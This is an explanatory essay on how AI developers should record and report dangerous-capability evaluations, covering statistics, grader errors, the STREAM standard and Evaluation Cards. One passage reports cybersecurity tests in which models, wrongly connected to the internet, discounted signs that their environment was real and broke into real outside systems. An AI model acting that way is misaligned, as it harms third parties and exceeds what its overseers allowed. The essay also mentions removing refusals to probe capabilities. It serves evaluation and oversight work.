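A company that claims a model lacks a dangerous capability has more to document than one that reports finding it. Testers who elicit the capability have shown that the model has it, however little effort they made, but a failure to elicit it shows little without a record of how they tried.

Testers can't assume that the scaffold that worked best last time will work best again. In agent results that Batzner and colleagues compared, switching to the scaffold Claude Code substantially raised accuracy with one version of Claude Opus and lowered it with another. Results also depend on the budget. The network points to UK government research on cyber tasks in which models succeeded more often when testers let them use more compute. The tester's record should therefore give the token and time limits and how many attempts hit them.

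The network also asks evaluators to record each change they made to the prompts or settings, why they made it and how it affected the results, and to list the settings they discarded. Suppose Larch published a score of 35% after three rounds of improvements. That score alone would not show how much each round had helped. If the scores had been 20%, 28% and 35%, a fourth round might well have raised the score further, and the company would have no basis for treating 35% as the model's limit. If they had been 34%, 35% and 35%, its testers would have had some reason to think that those methods would not raise the score much further.

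AI 800-2 treats comparability as a principle of test design. Comparability can conflict with thorough elicitation, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The network's answer is to grade every model's output the same way but allow different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. That seems right for a claim about a threshold, since an attacker will use whatever prompt works.

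Testers who keep adjusting a prompt on the same items may end up with one that works only on those items. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the items, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score. With Larch's 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the score. But this mistake usually inflates the result, so it is less dangerous when the claim is that a capability is absent. A company with so few tasks could reasonably tune on all of them if it said so.

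The record should also cover attempts to get around the model's refusals, whether the testers fine-tuned the model, and any output that mentions being tested. Such output matters because evaluation awareness can lower a score no matter how hard the testers work.

### How precise the score is

Take an invented test in which a grader flags 96 of 2,400 answers as harmful, or 4.0%, and the developer's threshold is 5%. If the answers are independent of one another, the standard error of a proportion *p* based on *n* answers is:

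SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error here is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,400) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 3.2% to 4.8%. The model passes because the whole interval is below 5%.

Test answers are often not independent. Suppose the 2,400 prompts are really 240 scenarios, each in ten different wordings. A model that gives a harmful answer to one wording will probably do so for some of the others, so ten answers about one scenario provide less information than ten answers about ten scenarios. For groups of equal size *m*, the correction is:

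SE (clustered) = SE × √( 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* )

The symbol *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.4 to 0.67 percentage points and the interval runs from 2.7% to 5.3%, so the same 96 flagged answers no longer show that the rate is below 5%. A reader can estimate *ρ* only if the developer has kept the individual results and marked which scenario each belongs to.

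The right interval also depends on what the claim is about. AI 800-3, a separate NIST report on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. The second is less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Safety claims are nearly always of this second kind, since they are about how a model behaves beyond the 2,400 particular prompts it was tested on. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty. In its trials with 22 language models and three benchmarks, these often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

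### Correcting for the grader's errors

None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the grader. Two figures describe those mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. The rate that the grader reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

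Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, a specificity of 0.995. If it catches 90% of harmful answers, the true rate is 0.035 / 0.895, or 3.9%. If it catches only half, the true rate is 0.035 / 0.495, or 7.1%.

| | Grader catches 90% | Grader catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
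| Harmful answers among the 2,400 | 94 | 170 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 85 | 85 |
| Harmless answers flagged by mistake | 11 | 11 |
| Total flagged | 96 | 96 |
| Harmful answers missed | 9 | 85 |
| True rate | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Agreement between grader and truth | 99% | 96% |

The developer sees 96 flagged answers in both cases. If we again treat the answers as independent, the corrected interval is 3.0% to 4.8% in the first case and 5.5% to 8.7% in the second, so the model clearly passes in the first and clearly fails in the second. The best estimate crosses the threshold when the grader's sensitivity falls below about 70%. Reports often omit sensitivity, and a general statement that the grader agrees with human judges can't replace it. Here, the grader that misses half of the harmful answers still agrees with human judges 96% of the time, because most answers are harmless.

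Having people check a random sample of answers doesn't work well for validating an automatic grader when harms are rare, although the network recommends comparing graders with human judgements on a "representative sample". At a true rate of 3.9%, a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about eight harmful ones. If the grader had caught seven of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 47% to nearly 100%, which includes both cases in the table.

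It would be better for people to read all 96 flagged answers and a random 600 of the 2,304 that the grader passed. They should find about two harmful answers among the 600 if the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, and about 22 if it catches half, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. The developer then has to scale up the number found in the 600 to estimate how many harmful answers the grader missed among all 2,304. If people find 22, the estimate is about 85 missed. Since the grader caught another 85, its sensitivity is 85 out of 170, or 50%. A developer that forgot to scale up would calculate 85 out of 107, or 79%, and would estimate the true rate of harmful answers at 4.4% instead of 7.1%. The record therefore has to explain how the developer chose the answers to check and state the resulting sensitivity.

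*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000 for its selection of mental-health conversations from a medical benchmark, checked against human review. Such figures apply only to the material they were measured on. A grader that detects one model's blunt harmful answers may miss another model's subtle ones, so a developer should measure sensitivity again for each new model. Human judges also make mistakes, so the developer should keep their instructions and individual verdicts along with the grader's.

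### When the recorded conditions are wrong

Careful records don't help if the test ran under different conditions from the ones they describe. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models took part in cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

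A scope statement based on those instructions would have described the environment as simulated, and a reader could have followed every link of the trace without noticing anything wrong. The instructions were evidence of what the testers intended, but somebody still had to check whether the machines could reach the internet. Testers can do this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before the run, saving the result, and logging all outgoing traffic until the run ends.

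This kind of mistake also makes the scores hard to interpret. A model with internet access can look up things it would otherwise have to know, but a model that spends its time on the wrong target may do worse at the assigned task. The developer can't assume these effects cancel out, and should exclude the affected runs or report them separately.

The US government has since issued advice on such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include collecting and retaining evidence, and checking that an agent is contained before letting it resume. NIST is also considering extending its general guidance on computer logs to cover the provenance of AI models and forensic evidence,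 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The three agencies count an event as a control incident only if the agent's actions were "uninstructed", meaning that neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to take them. If a model was told to break into a simulated network and broke into a real one, whether its actions were uninstructed depends on the exact wording of the task and which targets it named. An organisation can't determine this unless it has kept the system prompt and the task instructions.

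## Writing the report: what the reporting standards ask for

A developer that has kept all its run records still has to write a readable report. Readers could not learn from Larch's 400 transcripts why the company chose 50% as its threshold, or whether its staff disagreed about the result. Several groups have published standards for what a report should contain. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most useful for safety claims because it covers both the score and the reasoning before and after it.

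### STREAM's six groups of criteria

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. The last two columns of this table describe one criterion from each group.

| Group (number of criteria) | What a reader can find out | Minimum, for example | Full credit also needs |
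|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | What danger is the test about, and what score would matter? | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | What was in the test, and how reliable was the marking? | Whether the developer compared its automatic grader with people or another grader | A statistic for their agreement, or the reason for not comparing them |
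| Model elicitation (3) | Which system took the test, and how hard did the testers push it? | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How much effort they put into that, or why they didn't try |
| Model performance (3) | What did the model score, and how uncertain is the number? | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance (5) | Is that a high score? | How people scored on the same test | The uncertainty in their score, and any differences between their test and the model's |
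| Results interpretation (5) | What did the company conclude, and what would have changed its mind? | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the company registered this beforehand |

Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain tests. Three are for tests with human graders, three are for tests with automatic graders, and two are for tests without a human baseline. A test that has a human baseline and is graded by a model therefore has to meet 23 criteria.

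On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for full credit. Extra detail can't make up for a gap in the minimum. On elicitation, for instance, the minimum includes whether the model had tools, while the token limit counts only towards full credit, so a report that gives the token limit but doesn't mention tools scores zero. McCaslin and colleagues included half points to recognise good-faith efforts, but they don't consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion.

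The information also has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. Companies that document new models in addenda would have to copy the relevant details from the earlier card.

STREAM assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company can earn full credit for stating that it never compared its grader with anyone, if it briefly explains why, or for stating that it registered nothing in advance. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

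A report can earn full credit under STREAM without stating the grader's sensitivity, because for automatic graders STREAM accepts a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For the two invented graders in the last section, kappa would be 0.89 for the one that catches 90% of harmful answers and 0.62 for the one that catches half. The second grader made a clear failure look like a pass, even though statisticians often call a kappa of 0.62 "substantial" agreement.

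STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward, and some criteria already cover agents, for example by requiring a description of what counts as success. But no extension or second version seems to have appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) still treated version 1 as current in October 2025, and *Evaluation Cards* cited the original document in June 2026. A company reporting on cyberattacks, as in Larch's case, has to adapt the criteria itself.

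STREAM is also not enough for uplift studies. For these, McCaslin and colleagues point to the reporting guidelines for clinical trials and ask researchers to explain how they chose the task. The choice is difficult because a safe study may have to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous organism. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that tasks done only on paper were a good guide to realistic threats.

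### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose Larch's model report also contained this invented sentence:

> Larch performed below expert level on an internal virology test and does not pose a significant biological risk.

A version that meets most of STREAM's criteria might read:

> We are concerned that Larch could help people with a science degree but little laboratory experience to grow a known dangerous virus. Such people often get stuck when a procedure fails, so our test describes 200 failed experiments and asks for the fault and a remedy. The answers are in writing, so the test doesn't measure manual skill. Before testing, we told a government AI institute that we would rule out the capability only if the whole 95% interval was below 50% in every condition we tried. Two virologists wrote the questions and the marking scheme. Two others checked them and removed nine questions they disagreed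 on. Alder 3, an unmodified language model, used the scheme to mark each answer right or wrong. Three virologists marked a random 150 answers, and Alder 3 matched their majority verdict on 93% (Cohen's kappa 0.85). We tested a copy of the released version, larch-0402, fine-tuned not to refuse, and it refused no questions. We spent 80 hours improving a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and allowed 16,000 tokens per answer. Without tools or a scaffold, Larch averaged 41% over five full runs (95% interval 35% to 47%). With a tool for searching scientific papers, it averaged 46% over five runs (40% to 52%). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 58% (51% to 65%). Each had up to eight hours for a random 40 of the questions, with internet access but no AI. Because one of Larch's intervals extends above 50%, we can't rule out the capability, and we are releasing the model with our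 stronger biological safeguards. If both intervals had been below 50%, we would have used the standard ones. The safety team had twelve days to consider the results. One member thought the search tool unrealistic and wanted to rule the capability out, but the head of safety kept to the registered rule. We expect better tools to raise the score past 50% within six months.

The original sentence correctly said that Larch scored below the experts, but the company was worried about beginners, who might benefit from a model well below expert level. Meeting STREAM's criterion on alternative testing conditions also means reporting the result with the search tool, which the original sentence left out. That result changes the conclusion from "does not pose a significant biological risk" to "we can't rule out the capability".

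The new passage would still lose marks. It has no sample question and answer, so it would score zero on that criterion. It would get half marks on some other criteria because it leaves out the temperature setting and how the company recruited and motivated the experts.

### Evaluation Cards: from a benchmark's name to a number

STREAM helps a company write one report, but readers also have to compare that report with leaderboards, papers and other companies' cards, where the same benchmark name may refer to different tests. *Evaluation Cards* is an attempt to solve this problem by combining the run records in Every Eval Ever, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models. Its working website shows the combined record in a technical view for researchers and a plain-language view for policymakers.

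Each score has a path with five levels. The paper's example is the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. This statement includes only the top level, the *family* of related benchmarks (MATH). The second level is the *composite*, a named collection of several benchmarks, here the one published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The other three are the *benchmark* itself (MATH-500), the *split*, or part of the benchmark (advanced-math), and the *metric*, or scoring rule (accuracy).

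A later example in the paper gives GPT-5's MATH-500 score from Artificial Analysis as 98.9%, not 99.4%, and doesn't name a split. The two scores may come from different splits, but a reader can't tell without the full path for the 98.9% score. Another source, LLM Stats, gives 84.7% for the same model and benchmark.

The site then computes four signals about the evidence behind a score.

| Signal | What it checks | What it can't show |
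|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record contains the main settings needed for a rerun | Whether a rerun would give the same score, since it ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields describing the benchmark have something in them | Whether the benchmark is any good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Whether the reporter described its relationship with the developer honestly |
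| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% of the scale | Whether a difference is due to chance |

The reproducibility check has changed since the paper came out. In June it covered temperature and maximum output length, plus two more fields for agents. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, a guide by the group that runs the site, now lists eight items, including the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software and the number of attempts. According to the coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results are missing at least one item that applies to them.

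Passing this check is weak evidence for a safety claim, because none of the eight items covers the prompt or the active safeguards. A record of Larch's original test could pass without any sign that refusal training was on. Testers can also disclose less by leaving out any sign that the model was working as an agent, because the software then skips the two items that apply only to agents.

The completeness score is the average over the 28 fields, and a field with two of its four parts filled in counts as half. All fields have equal weight, so omitting whether anyone still maintains the benchmark lowers the score as much as leaving any other field blank.

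For comparability, the site divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the length of the scale. The two MATH-500 scores are 14.2 points apart on a 100-point scale, so they would trigger a warning. But suppose a company's threshold is 5% harmful answers, and the company reports 3% while an outside tester reports 7%. The gap is only four points, so the site shows no warning even though the scores are on opposite sides of the threshold. The signal also requires at least two reports, so it can't be used for a dangerous-capability test that only the developer has run.

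*Evaluation Cards* deliberately doesn't cover whether a score is good enough for safety or regulation. In the chain for Larch, it helps a reader trace the score down to the checkpoint, but the reader still needs something like STREAM for the threshold, the claim and the decision. The EvalEval Coalition tells policymakers that the cards don't replace an audit and only show how auditable a claim is.

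### Three other formats

The names of these proposals are easy to confuse. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a summary of one model's evaluations and is separate from *Evaluation Cards*. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation methods instead of models. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is part of ISED, the federal innovation ministry.

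| | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One model's evaluations | One evaluation method, whichever models take it | One evaluation and its results |
| Audience | Researchers, people choosing a model, oversight bodies | Developers, people choosing a model, regulators, researchers | The public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, with different detail for each |
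| Required fields | Types of input and output; languages tested; each capability and safety score with its benchmark, metric and prompting; outside risk assessments | 27 questions, some of them optional, on the evaluation's origin, what it measures, its data, its procedure and its reliability | Purpose; method; system and settings; uncertainty and limitations; conflicts of interest |
| Who fills them in | The model's developer | The people who created the evaluation | Whoever ran the evaluation |

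A factsheet can stop a developer from using a test for the wrong purpose. Bordes and colleagues filled one in for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and noted that it is unsuitable for safety assessment because it doesn't test for harmful outputs. Anyone who finds an MT-Bench score used to support a safety claim can cite that note. Bordes and colleagues want many model reports to link to the same factsheet, which saves work, but a link gets no credit under STREAM's single-document rule. A developer can satisfy both by linking to the factsheet and copying the details that the safety claim depends on into the model report.

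EvalCards are short, which makes them easy to read but can hide what a safety score means. Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for the open model OLMo 2 from its public documents. The only safety entry was 80.6, an average over six datasets, so the card didn't show how the model did on any one risk. They also entered "N.A" wherever they found no public information. A developer filling in its own card should distinguish tests it didn't run from tests it ran but whose results it isn't publishing.

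Their framework also includes a procedure for challenging a claim, which the other two formats lack. The developer would name the team responsible, publish its deadlines for replying, and correct any errors it confirms.

The Canadian guidance recommends a confidence interval for nearly every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. The guidance also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which helps readers decide whether they need a further independent test.

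None of the three formats has a field for the threshold or for the decision that followed the test. A company could complete all of them and still not explain why it considered its model safe to release.

### Box-ticking and lost time

Companies get credit for filling in a checklist's boxes, and a company under pressure may write whatever fills them. ISED warns that overly rigid formats encourage gaming. *Evaluation Cards* warns of a related risk, *safetywashing*, in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that their evaluations are good.

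McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone had reviewed the answers independently. Almost any paragraph would satisfy a broader question, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed. Asking for specifics makes empty answers harder to write, but a company can still leave details out without being noticed. Some details are required only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a company has skipped one.

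The EvalEval Coalition gives no grades or pass marks, but its completeness score is a percentage, which people will read as a grade. It would be safer for a developer to list the missing fields than to advertise the score.

Companies also complain about time, since they usually write model reports shortly before a launch. The passage about Larch is more than fifteen times as long as the sentence it replaced, and it covers only one test. But McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. They provide a three-page template and let a company describe its threat models and usual elicitation methods once for all its tests. If an outside organisation ran a test, it can fill in the parts it knows best. ISED points to another template, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

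McCaslin and colleagues hope their template will save time but haven't measured whether it does. Dhar and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether their format is useful, and they recommend studies that measure how much effort it takes to write a card and how well readers understand it.

Software can do part of the reporting. *Evaluation Cards* argues that people have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so it takes what it can from existing records such as Inspect logs. The EvalEval Coalition says that most of what its signals require takes little effort to disclose. But automatic extraction can make mistakes. The program that writes the benchmark descriptions checks that they are accurate but not that they include the most important information, and the matching software can confuse two benchmarks with ambiguous names.

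People have to write down the reasons for a threshold, the results that would have changed the conclusion, and any disagreement within the safety team, because logs don't contain them. A safety claim depends most on these parts. But a company that wrote its claim inventory and decision rule before testing will already have written down the threat model, the threshold and what results would refute the claim. It then has only the interpretation of the results left to write in the weeks before launch.

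A company that runs out of time can publish an incomplete record. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats an empty field as "a claim not made", and the site never fills one in with an estimate. This rule is sensible for a public database, where a partial record is better than none, but riskier for a company announcing that its model is safe, because the company chooses which fields to leave empty. If the company can't say which version it tested, which safeguards were on or what score would have changed its decision, it should postpone the safety claim and publish only the test result.

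## Checking published reports: what reviewers have found

A buyer or regulator who receives a finished model report can use STREAM to grade it. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro this way in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). A reader can copy most of their procedure.

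### How to grade a report

1. Choose one safety claim and find every test that the company cites in support of it.
2. Cross out the criteria that can't apply to the test in question.
3. For each remaining criterion, copy out the sentence, figure or table that answers it, or write that you found nothing.
4. Compare what you found with the minimum and then with the requirements for full credit, and give a reason for the grade.
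5. Have a second person grade the same test without seeing your marks, and then discuss the differences.
6. Send the grades to the developer, who may be able to point to something you missed.

Reed and colleagues refer to 28 criteria in one place and 23 in another because criteria that don't apply to a test are crossed out. Twenty-three apply to a test with a human baseline and a model as grader. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, so the six criteria about grading don't apply, and if the company gives no human baseline, three more don't apply either. That leaves 19 of the 28, the number that applied to two of the Gemini tests.

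Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, but for lack of time only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle the grades, voting in a few cases. If a company had withheld a detail for security reasons, they accepted a third party's attestation in its place. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to catch. Their grades don't show whether a procurement officer using the checklist for the first time would grade the reports the same way.

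### Three reports from spring 2025

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met in full. None of the reports met the other seven. These totals use the best grade that any test received on each criterion, so no single report achieved them, and individual tests did much worse.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
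| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of biology research tasks (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a weapons-knowledge test (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had described their chemical and biological tests in too little detail to grade, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

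All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the results gave no sign that o3 was better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct statement. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

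The harder format can reveal a difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* is 0.81, the score is 35%, and if *p* is 0.85, it is 44%, so a four-point improvement in judging single statements raises the score by nine points. A model that has to pick only the best answer can succeed while misjudging several of the others.

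Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. That is possible, but 59% would be a low ceiling, and there are other explanations. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. It also gave no labelled confidence interval, so the tie could partly be chance. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have cited it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison, as it did when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

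In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison has the same problem as the o3 one. It may overstate Gemini's ability because the experts took the test in a harder format than Gemini did, as a note under the chart discloses.

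In its Opus 4 report, Anthropic included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested factual knowledge or planning, which differ greatly in their usefulness to an attacker. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points in each direction.

The seven criteria that nobody met include a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The paper gives the first of these three different numbers, so the checklist is the best place to look it up. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a company might leave out a sample question because it could help an attacker or leak into training data, and might leave out elicitation details because a good method may be commercially valuable. They suggest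 removing the pathogen's name from the sample question and having an outside party attest to the elicitation details.

The last of the three omissions is harder to excuse on grounds of secrecy. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say how it would combine the results. Readers couldn't tell what Anthropic would conclude if a model passed four of six thresholds. Companies may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues would accept a list instead of a binding formula. The list would be published beforehand and name the results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. A company could depart from it if it explained why.

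### A first pass on a 2026 card

In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. It judges that Opus 5 "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk" and therefore applies the same level of safeguards, ASL-3, as for Claude Opus 4.8. A grader could use this passage to plan a search of the rest of the card.

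| STREAM criterion | In the summary passage | What to look for in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat model | Partly there: the kind of weapon, but not the attacker | Who the attacker is and which steps the model might help with |
| Results that would rule the capability in or out | Partly there: two named thresholds, but no scores | The score on each test that would have counted towards CB-2 |
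| Model version | The product name only | The checkpoint that took each test |
| Safeguards during the test | Not there, since ASL-3 describes the release | Whether the testers had removed the refusals |
| Conclusion linked to evidence | Partly there: a comparison with Mythos 5 | Both models' scores on the same tests, with their uncertainty |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Only implied: a higher risk than Mythos 5's | The result that would have shown this, and whether Anthropic set it in advance |

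These grades apply only to the summary, and a company can put the remaining details in later chapters without losing credit. But a grader should already follow up on the wording of this passage. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which a company can do as a precaution without having demonstrated them. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic makes a claim that needs more evidence. It judges that the model has these capabilities, and explains that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

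The decision about safeguards also depends on other models. To trace it, a reader needs the evidence on Mythos 5 and a description of the protections for Opus 4.8. This may mean reading three cards, unless the Opus 5 card repeats the details, as STREAM requires. A comparison between two models is also less certain than either score alone. If each score has a standard error of three points and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points.

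Graders should record which version of a card they used, because companies revise them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and the company published a list of corrections two days later. One correction credits an outside organisation, CAIS, with a contribution to the virology test. Another changes the setting at which Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort", so anyone who tried to repeat that result before the correction would have used the wrong setting. OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. An undated quotation from that card could refer to either set of results.

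This evidence doesn't show whether reports have improved since spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they graded only three documents, released within about ten weeks of each other, which isn't enough to show a trend. A list of corrections helps readers follow changes, but it doesn't meet any of the seven criteria that all three documents failed. Finding out whether reports have improved would require applying all the criteria to the full 2026 cards from the same three companies. The grader should pay most attention to those seven, since a longer report can still fail all of them.

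### Scores without settings

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results than three people could grade by hand, but checks much less about each one. By June 4, 2026, its database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The software grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and checked each combination for the few settings it treated at the time as the minimum for a rerun. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the software also looked for the plan and limits of the evaluation, and never found either.

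The EvalEval Coalition's more recent figure of 78% uses a longer list of settings, so the two figures can't be read as an improvement.

Developers did worse than outsiders on this check. The database had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the third parties' contained 16.6%. Comparing the same pairs is fairer than comparing results across the whole database, where developers and outsiders may report different kinds of test. But the comparison still covers only what reached the database. Some results arrive through testing software that can record settings automatically, while others come from leaderboards that may show only a score. A developer could have stated the temperature in its own report and still have a blank field here, so the finding is a good reason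 to look for the settings but only weak evidence that the developer never published them.

The database had 181 cases in which several organisations had reported a score for the same model, benchmark and scoring rule. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. This doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong, because for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported anything, so there was no second score to compare. The 94 conflicting cases are fewer than one in 500 of all the combinations. Cases with several reports may also be untypical, because people have more reason to rerun a test when a score looks suspicious.

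Some of the conflicts may come from the software that matches names. When the researchers checked a random sample of 200 benchmark names, the software had identified 77.4% correctly, compared with 98.3% for models. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one entry shows Llama 3.2 scoring 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model. Readers would need to know which version each organisation tested to tell whether the scores conflict.

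The database also has a median completeness score of only 10.7% for benchmark documentation, mostly because of gaps in the database's own coverage. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated description. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, the 64 with such a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A low score therefore usually means that the software hasn't yet described the benchmark, regardless of what its creators have published.

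The collection favours English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it includes only results that were submitted or collected automatically. Its safety results are less likely than others to come only from the developer, which was the sole source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. This partly contradicts the idea that companies are especially likely to withhold safety results. But some of the most consequential claims rest on private tests of dangerous capabilities, like Larch's 40 break-ins, which a public database would probably miss.

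### Counting the claims that have support

Missing settings make a score hard to rerun, but they don't show whether the claim based on that score has any support. Two studies listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, assessed individual claims. In the 2026 study *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models.

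| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the weakest support, which fits the evidential inversion that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. Still, only a minority of them were unsubstantiated. Nearly half fell in the middle, where a developer may need to add only a few details and graders are most likely to disagree about how to classify a claim.

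Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims with good support, which is almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from 92 documents, or about 4.5 from each, and a developer who documents one claim well probably documents the others well too. If the correlation between claims from the same document were *ρ* = 0.2, the interval would widen to about 32% to 44%. Neither interval allows for grading errors. The sample is also limited as evidence about the largest companies, since Hugging Face hosts models from developers of every size and Stanford wrote the HELM reports itself.

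In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test, asking whether an outsider could verify a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims in 16 documents from 12 developers, 21% passed. With so few claims, the uncertainty runs from roughly 13% to 33% even if the claims are independent, and Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. The reasons claims failed may be more useful than the percentage. The main ones were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the material needed to check the claim. A developer can fix ambiguous wording quickly, but solving the access problem may require an outside body with permission to see confidential evidence.

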